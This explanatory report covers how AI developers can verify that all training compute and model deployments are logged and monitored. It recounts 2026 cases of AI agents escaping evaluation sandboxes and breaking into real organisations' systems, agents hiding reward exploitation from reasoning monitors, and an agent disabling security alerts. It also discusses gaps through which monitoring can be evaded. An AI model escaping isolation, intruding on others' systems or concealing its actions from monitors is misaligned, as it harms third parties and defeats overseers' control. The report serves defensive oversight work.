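# Verifying that all AI training compute and model deployments are covered by monitoring and logging

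## What it means for monitoring to cover everything

Companies that build advanced AI models record what the models do and use software and people to check those records for signs of trouble. This monitoring covers only the systems connected to it. Verifying coverage means establishing how much of a developer's AI activity is connected, and whether anything is running that nobody has counted. The methods come largely from financial auditing, computer security and arms control. The need for them became concrete in July 2026, when AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI. The company had monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer does not intend), but it had not switched them on in that environment.

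The agents were doing internal cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had found a way onto the internet by July 8, and on July 11 they broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted until July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI began the investigation that led to its own agents only after an alert on July 19, at least eleven days after the agents reached the internet and eight days after they broke into Hugging Face. It identified the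 agents as the source on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI writes that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". According to the technical report, this monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads. OpenAI knew about the evaluations, which were listed openly in its own evaluation index, and its existing monitors were suitable for them.

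OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its newer monitors switched on, and described its monitoring system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI (2026) reported that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the real breach occurred. OpenAI believes that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents, according to The Tribune. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. It is also unclear which event counts as the first escape. According to the technical report, agents were on the internet on July 8, and another agent got past the outbound controls late on July 9. The 30-hour figure fits the later date better.

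Another reason to be careful with the result is that OpenAI used hindsight during its investigation to refine a monitor to detect the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. If the monitors in the replay included those refinements, their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. A live case from September 2026 is more informative. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have isolated it, and Diario TI reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

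### What there is to count

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, usually a graphics processor or a similar chip. A cluster is a large group of these chips connected by a fast network so that many can work on one problem. Some developers own their clusters, while others rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing time. Rented machines run under a cloud account, which links them to a customer and a bill. One developer may have many accounts, managed by different teams. A workload is one job on AI chips: a training run, an evaluation, or a server that answers requests with a finished model.

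A deployment is a running copy of a model that people or programs can use. An internal deployment serves the developer's own staff and software, and an external one serves outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "internal deployment" only for employees' practical work and has a separate research stage, in which staff train, test and use models in sandboxes. Under that scheme, the July evaluations belong to research, so a promise to monitor every internal deployment would not have covered them. OpenAI has since set a separate rule for research, which requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of its GPT‑5.6 Sol use tools.

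Logging means recording what a workload does, such as the text a model reads and writes, the tools it uses and the network connections it opens. Monitoring means having software or people examine those records, or the live activity, for problems. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026, as The Indian Express described them in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend separate measures for each: write-once storage for agents' transcripts, so that nobody can alter them afterwards, and a live system that can alert a person and pause a run. In July, OpenAI was logging the agents' activity without this kind of live monitoring. The transcripts let OpenAI reconstruct the agents' reasoning in detail weeks later, but no misalignment monitor was reading them at the time.

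### Coverage and its denominator

Coverage is the share of all relevant activity that somebody, or some software, monitors:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{monitored activity}}{\text{all activity}}$$

Measuring coverage requires the number of monitored workloads and the total number of workloads. The first is easier to find, because monitored workloads leave traces in the monitoring system that a checker can count. The total also includes workloads that may have left no trace in any system the checker has looked at.

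Suppose a developer knows of 1,000 workloads and monitors 990 of them, so it reports 99% coverage. If another 250 workloads are running unlisted and unmonitored, the true coverage is 990 out of 1,250, or 79%. The developer would see the same 990 monitoring streams and the same ten known gaps whether or not those extra workloads existed.

True coverage is the share of listed workloads that are monitored (99%) multiplied by the share of existing workloads that are listed (1,000 of 1,250, or 80%). If the developer attaches monitors to its last ten known workloads, reported coverage rises to 100%, but true coverage rises only to 80%, the most it can reach by monitoring listed workloads. This calculation assumes that unlisted workloads are also unmonitored. That is usually a fair guess, but a monitor on a gateway that all model traffic must pass through could cover a workload that nobody had listed.

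The missing 250 are also unlikely to be a random sample, so an unmonitored 1% of workloads may carry far more than 1% of the danger. Work tends to be left off a list because it is new, experimental, short-lived or outside the standard tools, and those are often the conditions in which a model's behaviour is least familiar. The July evaluations were on a list, but they show how risk can concentrate in a gap in coverage. They ran with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

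A coverage percentage also depends on its unit. Suppose one of the ten known but unmonitored workloads is a training run that uses half of the developer's chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Coverage of the 1,000 known workloads is then 99% by number of workloads but at most 50% by chip-hours. Counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, would give another figure. The class of activity matters just as much. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported an estimate of 75% to 94%. This was the share of internal agent traffic *eligible* for monitoring, and only for models at least as powerful as GPT‑5.5.

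A coverage figure also needs to specify which kind of monitoring it counts. OpenAI's cybersecurity tools monitored the research environment throughout the incident, and one of them produced the July 19 alert, but the chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misaligned behaviour, did not cover the evaluations. Without specifying the kind of monitoring, a report could truthfully have counted those evaluations as either monitored or unmonitored.

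### From a workload to a reviewer

Any check of coverage must establish that the list of training compute and model deployments is complete, that each item on it is instrumented (has working logging and monitoring), and that the resulting records reach someone who can act on them. All three are necessary, and OpenAI had a failure of each kind over the summer.

The list was incomplete during the clean-up. By July 23, according to the technical report, OpenAI had recorded every workload involving the family of internal research models as shut off. On July 29 it shut down one more, a low-traffic checkpoint (a saved state of a model from some point in its training) from the same family. The list had been missing this workload for six days, even though the company was in a full-scale emergency response and looking for exactly such workloads. Low traffic may well have helped it go unnoticed, though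 that is a guess.

Instrumentation is where the July evaluations failed, since OpenAI knew about them and had not connected the monitors.

Records of an agent's activity must also reach a reviewer who can recognize what they show. An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not recognize the significance of such activity. Alerts can also fail to reach people for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. False alarms also limit how many alerts a company can send to people around the clock. Diario TI reports that in the system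 OpenAI described in October, only alerts from its most advanced training runs can page a responder at any hour. Most other traffic produces pages during working hours, and paging is off for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Even if all three answers are good, a monitor with full coverage can still fail to recognise problems it sees. As OpenAI puts it, "Monitors may miss misbehavior". A rare enough failure may also take long observation to show up. Engineers call the share of real problems that a monitor flags its recall. If problems were spread evenly over all activity, a monitor with 79% coverage could flag at most 79% of them, and with 90% recall on the activity it covers, it would flag about 71%.

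People can also misjudge what a monitor shows them. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, the same test that later led to the break-in, and identified the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. The workload had a monitor, the alert fired and a person read it, so better coverage would not have changed the outcome. So OpenAI's replay is evidence that an alert would have come in time, but much weaker evidence that somebody would have stopped the agents.

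### Correct entries and missing entries

Auditors have long distinguished between false entries in a list and missing ones. To check a warehouse's stock records for false entries, an auditor picks items from the records and looks for them on the shelves. The auditor then picks goods from the shelves and looks for them in the records to see whether any are missing. Auditors test other lists for completeness, meaning that nothing is left out, in the same way, by starting from the things the list should cover.

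Checking that the entries on a list are correct doesn't show whether the list is complete. If a checker inspects every workload listed by the developer with 1,000 known workloads, the checker will find that all 1,000 exist and that ten lack monitoring. The checker will learn nothing about the other 250 workloads, because a sample drawn from the list can't include unlisted workloads, however large the sample is. If the checker instead picks 50 workloads at random from everything the chips are running, about ten of them should have no entry on the list.

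It is difficult to establish what the chips are actually running. Checking that a list is complete requires a starting point that doesn't come from the list, and a warehouse floor provides one much more readily than a company with several clusters and many cloud accounts. An unmonitored workload is more like an unrecorded debt than a crate left off a warehouse inventory. A firm has little reason to invent debts but may have reason to leave some out, so auditors look through later payments for bills missing from the books.

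### Who checks whom

Where a check can start depends on who is doing it. A developer's own security team usually has the best access, since it can inspect machines, accounts and code directly. But it is checking its colleagues on behalf of its employer, and it may not hear what a research group has noticed, as the observation from late May illustrates.

A cloud provider keeps its own records of which accounts exist, which machines they rent and for how long. Because the customer did not write these records, they are useful for checking whether the customer's monitoring leaves anything out. The provider normally knows much less about what a workload is doing, and it knows nothing about chips that the customer owns or rents from another provider.

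Outside evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them. The METR and Redwood exercise, which ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026, was unusually deep for the field, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but it took place under tight terms. Each organisation sent one researcher, who was escorted on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators did not verify OpenAI's repairs. METR first announced that OpenAI had fixed all the vulnerabilities, but it amended that notice on October 29. According to Diario TI, OpenAI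 says that most are fixed and one fix is still in progress. This kind of arrangement can uncover real faults in monitoring, as this one did, but it gives outsiders a weaker basis for believing that monitoring covers everything, because the developer controls the access and part of the publication.

A regulator can have the legal power to demand records and punish false ones, which an invited evaluator lacks. But if it starts from the company's own filings, it can check only what they list, and it needs another source to establish that nothing is missing. Another state checking compliance with an international agreement has the hardest position. It may have no access beyond what the agreement grants and good reason to doubt the operator's honesty, and the operator may not have declared an entire cluster.

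## Listing the clusters, accounts and deployments that exist

An inventory is the maintained list of a developer's clusters, cloud accounts, workloads and deployments. Developers mostly have to assemble it from records that departments already keep for other purposes. Finance tracks what the company is paying for, and engineers track which chips are free. Each record covers only part of what is running.

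A large developer runs too many clusters, accounts and deployments for anyone to keep a list of them by hand. In December 2024, OpenAI mentioned its "hundreds of Kubernetes clusters globally", a detail the software developer Simon Willison highlighted in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. Kubernetes is software for running programs across many machines, and a Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines managed by one copy of it. A hall of AI chips, also called a cluster, may contain several Kubernetes clusters, so the inventory has to specify which kind it counts.

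### Where the entries come from

For a developer that owns its chips, the most reliable records are those of physical hardware. Purchase orders give the number of chips the company bought, and rack records give the data centre and slot where each machine sits. Chips are expensive, so finance departments have good reason to keep these records carefully, and the supplier holds a matching invoice. But rack records don't show whether a machine is idle, training a model or serving one, and they don't cover rented chips.

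The cloud provider's billing data is the nearest equivalent for rented chips. Large providers let a customer group its accounts under one organisation, whose administrator can list every account in it and what each spends. The list leaves out accounts outside the organisation, such as one that a research group opened on a company credit card or one that came with a start-up the developer bought. Expense claims and acquisition papers would reveal these. Bills also show little about individual workloads, because a developer that reserves 1,000 chips for a year pays the same whatever runs on them.

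The closest thing to a list of workloads is the record kept by the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to waiting jobs. It shows who submitted each job, which machines it used, and when it started and ended. It doesn't include programs that people start by logging in to a machine directly. It may also show a lot of separate work as one job, such as when an engineer reserves a block of chips for a week and runs forty evaluations on it. A list of the programs running on the machines themselves would show the work missing from the scheduler's record.

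Identity systems hold the accounts of people and programs, along with their API keys, the secret strings that a program presents to use a service. These records show who *could* use a model, and even that information can be out of date. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) describes nearly 3,000 keys that the firm Truffle Security found in public website code. Site owners had put them there for services such as embedded maps, and Google had treated keys of this type as project identifiers for billing. The keys could also be used to access Google's Gemini models. A list of keys by original purpose would have missed the Gemini access, so the inventory should record what each key can be used for today.

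Key records are also weak because they identify a key's holder, not the person using it. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, the evaluator that later examined OpenAI's monitoring, and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. METR (2026) disclosed the theft in August. The attackers' activity would look like METR's own in a list of keys and owners. Unusual spending or unfamiliar network addresses would be signs of theft.

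A model registry lists the saved versions of each model, and storage systems can record which account read which file. A server has to load a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, before it can run the model, so these access records can reveal a deployment that appears on no other list. But they show only that somebody loaded the weights, not whether the server is still running. If somebody copies the weights to another disk, the records won't include reads of that copy.

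An inference endpoint is the network address where a running model accepts requests. If all requests pass through one gateway, its list of endpoints will cover most deployments in ordinary use. It will miss models that run inside a training job. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model under training produces large amounts of text that may never pass through the gateway.

Network discovery software tries every address on a network and records which ones respond, so it can find a machine that appears in no other record. It can only find machines on the networks it scans, and a response seldom reveals which model a machine is running. Attackers use the same technique. In May 2026, METR saw attackers systematically probing its public infrastructure. They tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident, but failed. METR counted the episode as a near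 miss.

### A six-hour server

Suppose an agent is doing a research task on a cluster that its developer rents. It wants to know whether last night's checkpoint has become better at programming, so at 02:10 it starts a model server, runs an evaluation against it for six hours and shuts it down. A usable inventory entry might look like this:

| Field | Value in the example | Where the value comes from |
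|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | eval-server-7f3a, never reused | The inventory, when the server starts |
| Owner | The researcher who gave the agent its task | Identity system |
| Model version | Checkpoint 41,200 of a named training run | Model registry |
| Location | Cloud provider, account, cluster and machines | Cloud and scheduler records |
| Parent workload | The job in which the agent is running | Scheduler |
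| Start and expiry | 02:10; expires at 10:10 unless someone renews it | Scheduler |
| Monitoring status | Transcripts logged; chain-of-thought monitor last received data at 08:05 | Monitoring system |

The owner should be a person, so that someone can answer questions about the server after the agent's job has ended. If the server turns out to have been doing something harmful, investigators can use the parent workload to find everything else that the same agent started. An accurate model version makes it possible to search by model family, which could have found the workload that OpenAI missed for six days in July, provided that the workload had an entry.

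The inventory can help find forgotten servers by raising an alert when a server is still responding after its expiry time and nobody has renewed it. It should take each server's monitoring status, and the time of the last record received, from the monitoring system itself, because an owner who marks a server as "monitored" may only be planning to set up monitoring.

Many of the sources would miss this server. The purchase records have nothing because the developer rents the chips, and the cloud bill doesn't change if the developer has already reserved them. The scheduler shows a new job if the agent asked for more chips, but only the parent job if the agent started the server on chips it already had. The weight storage should show that the agent's account read the checkpoint at about 02:10. That is probably the most dependable trace, though it doesn't by itself show that the read led to a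 running server.

### How often to look

Network security has had fixed schedules for this kind of search for some time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue compulsory security instructions to civilian agencies of the US federal government. Its *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* (2022) required them to run automated discovery of the equipment on their networks every seven days from April 3, 2023, according to The CyberWire's *CISA issues Binding Operational Directive 23-01*. Agencies also had to check everything they found for known security flaws every 14 days, and Forrester's *CISA Releases Directives On Asset Discovery And Vulnerability Enumeration* notes that they had to update the signatures used in those checks within 24 hours of a vendor's release. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, but CISA recommended that everyone adopt its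 standards.

A weekly scan would almost always miss the six-hour server. If a server runs for a time $d$ and scans happen at intervals of $T$, and the server starts at a random moment, the chance that a scan finds it running is

$$P(\text{found}) = \frac{d}{T} \quad \text{for } d \le T$$

With $d$ = 6 hours and $T$ = 168 hours, this gives about 3.6%. A developer whose agents start 100 such servers a week should expect a weekly scan to find three or four of them. But if the evaluations always run overnight and the scan always runs on Sunday at noon, the scan will never find any. A scan would have to run at least every six hours to catch every six-hour server.

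According to the security vendor NopSec, the directive excludes online software that another company manages and short-lived assets such as containers, which are packaged programs that can start and disappear within minutes. AI workloads often run in containers, so an AI developer that copied the directive exactly would have a good list of its permanent machines but could have almost no list of what ran on them.

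Scanning every address is also practical only on networks with few enough addresses. NopSec writes that the weekly discovery must cover at least all the addresses an agency uses under IPv4, the older internet addressing system. A large private IPv4 network has about 16.8 million addresses, which is few enough to scan. Under the newer system, IPv6, a single standard subnet has $2^{64}$ addresses, and a scanner trying a million a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

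It is better to record short-lived work as it starts. Cloud platforms and schedulers can send an event to the inventory whenever they create a machine or job, however briefly it exists. Scanning then checks for machines that produced no event.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the US government, leaves more of the detail to each organisation. Control CM-8 in its general security catalogue calls for an accurate inventory that includes every component of a system and counts none twice. Each organisation chooses how often to review it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organisations have mechanisms for listing their AI systems, with resources in line with the risks. A developer could meet that recommendation with a list of products, which would omit the six-hour server.

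### Names for agents

The example assumed that the agent had its own account. If it had used the researcher's login, the access records would have attributed the 2:10 a.m. checkpoint read to the researcher. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system could have its own identifier, which others could use to look up information about it. In 2025 Microsoft introduced a similar commercial product, Entra Agent ID, which gives agents built with some of its tools an entry in the same directory that companies use for staff accounts.

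A register of this kind covers agents whose tools enrol them automatically. It doesn't cover agents written as ordinary programs, or copies that an agent starts of itself under a shared account. The useful measure of adoption would be the share of running agents that have their own identities, and a product launch isn't evidence of that share.

### What auditors found in self-reported lists

US federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI "use cases", the tasks for which they use AI or plan to. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the inventories for fiscal year 2022. The review covered 23 civilian agencies, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*. GAO left out the Department of Defense because it had recently reported on AI there. Twenty agencies listed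 a total of 1,241 use cases.

Five of the 20 agencies gave comprehensive information on every use case in their AI inventories. The other 15 had incomplete and inaccurate data. Thirteen left out details that the government's instructions required, such as the office responsible or a contact person, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. MeriTalk reported that two inventories contained entries the agencies later decided were not AI.

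The most serious gap for anyone trying to monitor these systems was in the life-cycle stage field. GAO counted 516 use cases as planned and 228 as in production, but the stage was unknown for another 346. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether 28% of the entries were running.

These figures cover only the entries that agencies submitted. An auditor could estimate how many AI systems the agencies failed to list by starting from contracts or from software installed on agency computers.

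A change in an inventory's total is hard to interpret. A 2025 GAO report on generative AI used inventories from 11 agencies. Its figures add up to 571 AI use cases in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, with generative AI use cases rising from 32 to 282. The Department of the Interior went from 38 entries to 180, while the Department of Energy went from 178 to 79. Readers can't tell from the counts whether the Department of Energy stopped using some systems, merged entries or changed its definition of a use case. They could tell if the inventory kept old entries, each with an end date and a reason for its removal.

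### Tests on contractors' premises

Some of a developer's riskiest activity happens in systems that another company controls. Developers hire outside firms to test new models before release, and these firms often build the simulated networks for the tests. Irregular, an Israeli security company, did this for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. During its tests in 2026, models from all four broke into the systems of real organisations.

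The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one. Some models attacked the real site and got into its production database.

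Anthropic had the evidence in its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and by the next day had found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the first cases it found dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

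The logs existed for months, but nobody was watching them closely enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss something this rare. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47%, chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its samples.

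Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. It covered the runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, and it used AI agents to find them. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, staff found a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that the search had left out. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The wider search is much better evidence because it looked for traces of internet access in the transcripts instead of relying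 on the company's belief about which environments were connected.

The other three developers learned of their incidents from Irregular:

| Developer | When the incidents happened | How the developer found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | Its own search of transcripts | July 30; fourth incident in September |
| OpenAI | Not given | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
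| Meta | Not given | Irregular told it | August 5 |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular told it in late July | September |

Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. Irregular, which reviewed its logs after working with a customer on the problem, told OpenAI two days later (OpenAI, 2026). Meta gave a similar account in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, and Google did so in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. None of these statements establishes whether the developer already held transcripts that would have shown the attack. The dates suggest that OpenAI, Meta and Google might have remained unaware for longer if Anthropic hadn't searched its own transcripts.

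Outsiders had no way to count the affected developers. On August 7, when three had come forward, a reporter asked Irregular whether there were more, and a spokesperson declined to go into details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had notified every relevant developer in late July, so by its own account it already knew about Google when the reporter asked. The public learned about Google roughly seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

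The companies also count the events differently. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations but doesn't publish the number of simulations, so outsiders can't calculate the number of incidents from the rate.

Irregular gives a plausible reason why the attacks were hard to spot. Models in these tests are supposed to carry out attacks, so ordinary security monitors raise alarms about most of what they do. A monitor would have to distinguish the exercise's targets from real systems. The attacks on real systems also usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

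Monitoring network traffic can avoid part of this difficulty. On July 25, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, began a separate evaluation in which it deliberately gave models internet access. On July 28, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of the test. Three days is a long time for an agent to be active on the internet, but far shorter than the months that passed in the Irregular cases. OpenAI heard about the activity on August 3, six days after the institute detected it.

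An inventory entry for an outside test therefore also needs to state who runs the environment, who holds the model transcripts and the network logs, who watches each of them, and how quickly one party must tell the other about a problem. It should also give the date of the last test of the internet connection, because everyone wrongly believed that there was no internet access. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation and to monitor runs continuously. At the end of August it was still writing companion rules for partners who use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for work other than evaluations.

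## Testing whether each listed system is really logged and monitored

A system can have a complete inventory entry and still go unmonitored. The program that forwards its logs may have crashed, or an update may have changed their format so that the monitoring software can't read them. To find such faults, testers trace an action from when the system takes it to when a person reads about it, and check whether the record is lost at any step.

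### One action, six steps

Suppose that at 03:14 the model on the six-hour server runs a command that tries to reach an outside website. The software that carries out the model's commands should produce an event, a short record of the time, the workload, the command and the result. A program called a collector sends the event to central storage. Monitoring software examines the event there and raises an alert if it looks suspicious. A person then has to read the alert.

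The system may never record the event. Logging may be off for this kind of job, or an engineer may have given the model a new tool without connecting the tool to the logs. Software can run a daily configuration check on every listed system, comparing its settings with the required ones, but this only shows that logging is supposed to be on. To find out whether logging works, a tester can have the server do something harmless and recognisable, such as requesting a test web address containing a unique code, then search the central storage for that code. The tester should repeat this for each tool the model can use, because logging can work for one tool and fail for another.

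If the collector crashes, central storage receives nothing, just as it does when a server is idle. Engineers tell the two apart with a heartbeat, a small message that the collector sends at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened. Several missed heartbeats in a row mean that something is wrong. A collector may keep sending heartbeats after it has lost access to the log file, so they're more useful if each one includes the number of the last event the collector handled.

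Numbering the events also exposes losses on the way to storage. If storage holds events 4,100 and 4,181 from a server but none in between, 80 records are missing. Losses at the end are harder to spot, because if the last stored event is 4,100, the server may have stopped working at that point. A closing record with the total count, or the number in the last heartbeat, would reveal them. Sequence numbers can't reveal an event that the server never recorded, because it never received a number.

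A tester can also compare the events sent with the events stored. Matching each event's number is safer than comparing totals, because collectors often resend an event when they get no confirmation, and storage may then hold it twice. If 100 events went missing and another 100 were stored twice, the totals would still match.

A stored event may go unexamined because the monitor has a backlog, processes only the beginning of long transcripts, or checks only a sample. If the monitor records a result and a time for each event it examines, a tester can count the stored events that have neither. Flaws in the monitoring system are harder to find this way. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research found one at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

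The monitor may flag the event without anyone receiving an alert, perhaps because a later filter treats it as a false alarm or because the alert goes to a team that no longer exists. The person who receives the alert may be asleep, or may dismiss it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. An unannounced drill tests both steps. Testers plant a suspicious event and measure how long it takes for somebody to acknowledge the alert and how long it takes for somebody to make the right decision. At least one person outside the response team has to know about the drill, so that the responders don't shut down real work because of it.

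### Planted attacks

OpenAI and Anthropic already test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to show an AI agent doing something harmful. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concluded that the two companies had published too little for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

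Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the planted transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reached a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts, so if a monitor flags 90% of planted attacks and the filters keep 80% of those, a person sees only 72%. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection.

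These figures are reliable only if the planted attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their training rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning, according to the Indian outlet NDTV Profit. Transcripts in which the agent states its plan to cheat are much easier to catch, so a monitor could score well on them and still miss cheating that the agent hides. To avoid teaching models to hide misbehavior, OpenAI leaves a model's reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a training sample.

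### What "monitored" can mean

Small losses add up along the way. Suppose a developer's rules require monitoring of a million agent actions in a day. If 99% of them produce an event, 98% of those events reach storage and software examines 95% of the stored events, then the share that software examines is

$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 0.92$$

Suppose also that the monitors pass 300 of these actions on to a person:

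| Status | Actions | Share of eligible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for monitoring under the rules | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Produced an event | 990,000 | 99% |
| Logged (the event is in storage) | 970,200 | 97% |
| Examined by software | 921,690 | 92% |
| Seen by a person | 300 | 0.03% |

A developer could describe any of these shares as its monitoring coverage, and readers could mistake the first for the fourth. The fourth is tiny because people look mainly at what software has flagged. OpenAI's statement in November that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, for example, describes which systems have a monitor, and it would be true even if some of their records never arrived.

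The multiplication is valid only if each percentage is a share of what remained after the previous step. The result is also an average, so the same figure could mean that every workload is losing about 8% of its records or that one workload in twelve is sending none. The second case is far more dangerous, because an agent in that workload could act for days without leaving any record. A server is also more likely to drop records when an agent is keeping it unusually busy, which may be when those records matter most. A developer should therefore report the worst workloads along with the average.

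Even "examined by software" can mean anything from a check by a classifier to a reading by an AI reviewer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system in which classifiers that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces, then pass possible problems to AI investigators that use more. By late October, according to NDTV Profit, an AI reviewer read whatever the classifiers had flagged plus a random 5% of the rest. If the classifiers missed ten separate incidents, all ten would still count as "examined by software", but the AI reviewer would have only about a 40% chance of reading at least one of them.

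Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex skip the classifiers. The AI reviewer reads them directly at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A single turn can be long, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For the most sensitive workloads, a further investigator compares the transcript with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation. This could catch an agent whose network traffic looks suspicious even though its transcript looks harmless.

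Human involvement varies just as much. Where paging is on, a high-priority security alert usually reaches OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes. For customers' deployments, OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers. The system can pause some conversations and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Both arrangements count as monitoring, but a coverage figure that combined them would be hard to interpret.

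### Protecting the records from changes

Investigators can rely on a log only if nobody has changed it since. One way to detect changes is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint $h_i$ of each record depends on the record's content $r_i$ and on the fingerprint before it:

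$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

If someone edits record 500, its fingerprint and every later one no longer match. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a free tool of this kind, written by Brian Kuan, that records an AI agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Anyone with the file can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

A chain gives little protection against the person who keeps it. That person could delete all of Tuesday's records and recompute the later fingerprints, and the shortened file would pass the check. They could also edit a record and recompute the chain in the same way. Help Net Security, however, presents the weakness as a problem of missing records and treats a self-held chain as proof that nobody has altered the remaining ones.

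The remedy for both is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. If the witness stored a count of 12,000 at midnight and the file now has 11,700 records up to that time, 300 are gone. If someone changed a record without removing any, the fingerprints will differ. Records are protected only once the witness receives the count and fingerprint, so if it receives them hourly, someone could still change the last hour's records undetected. The witness also can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

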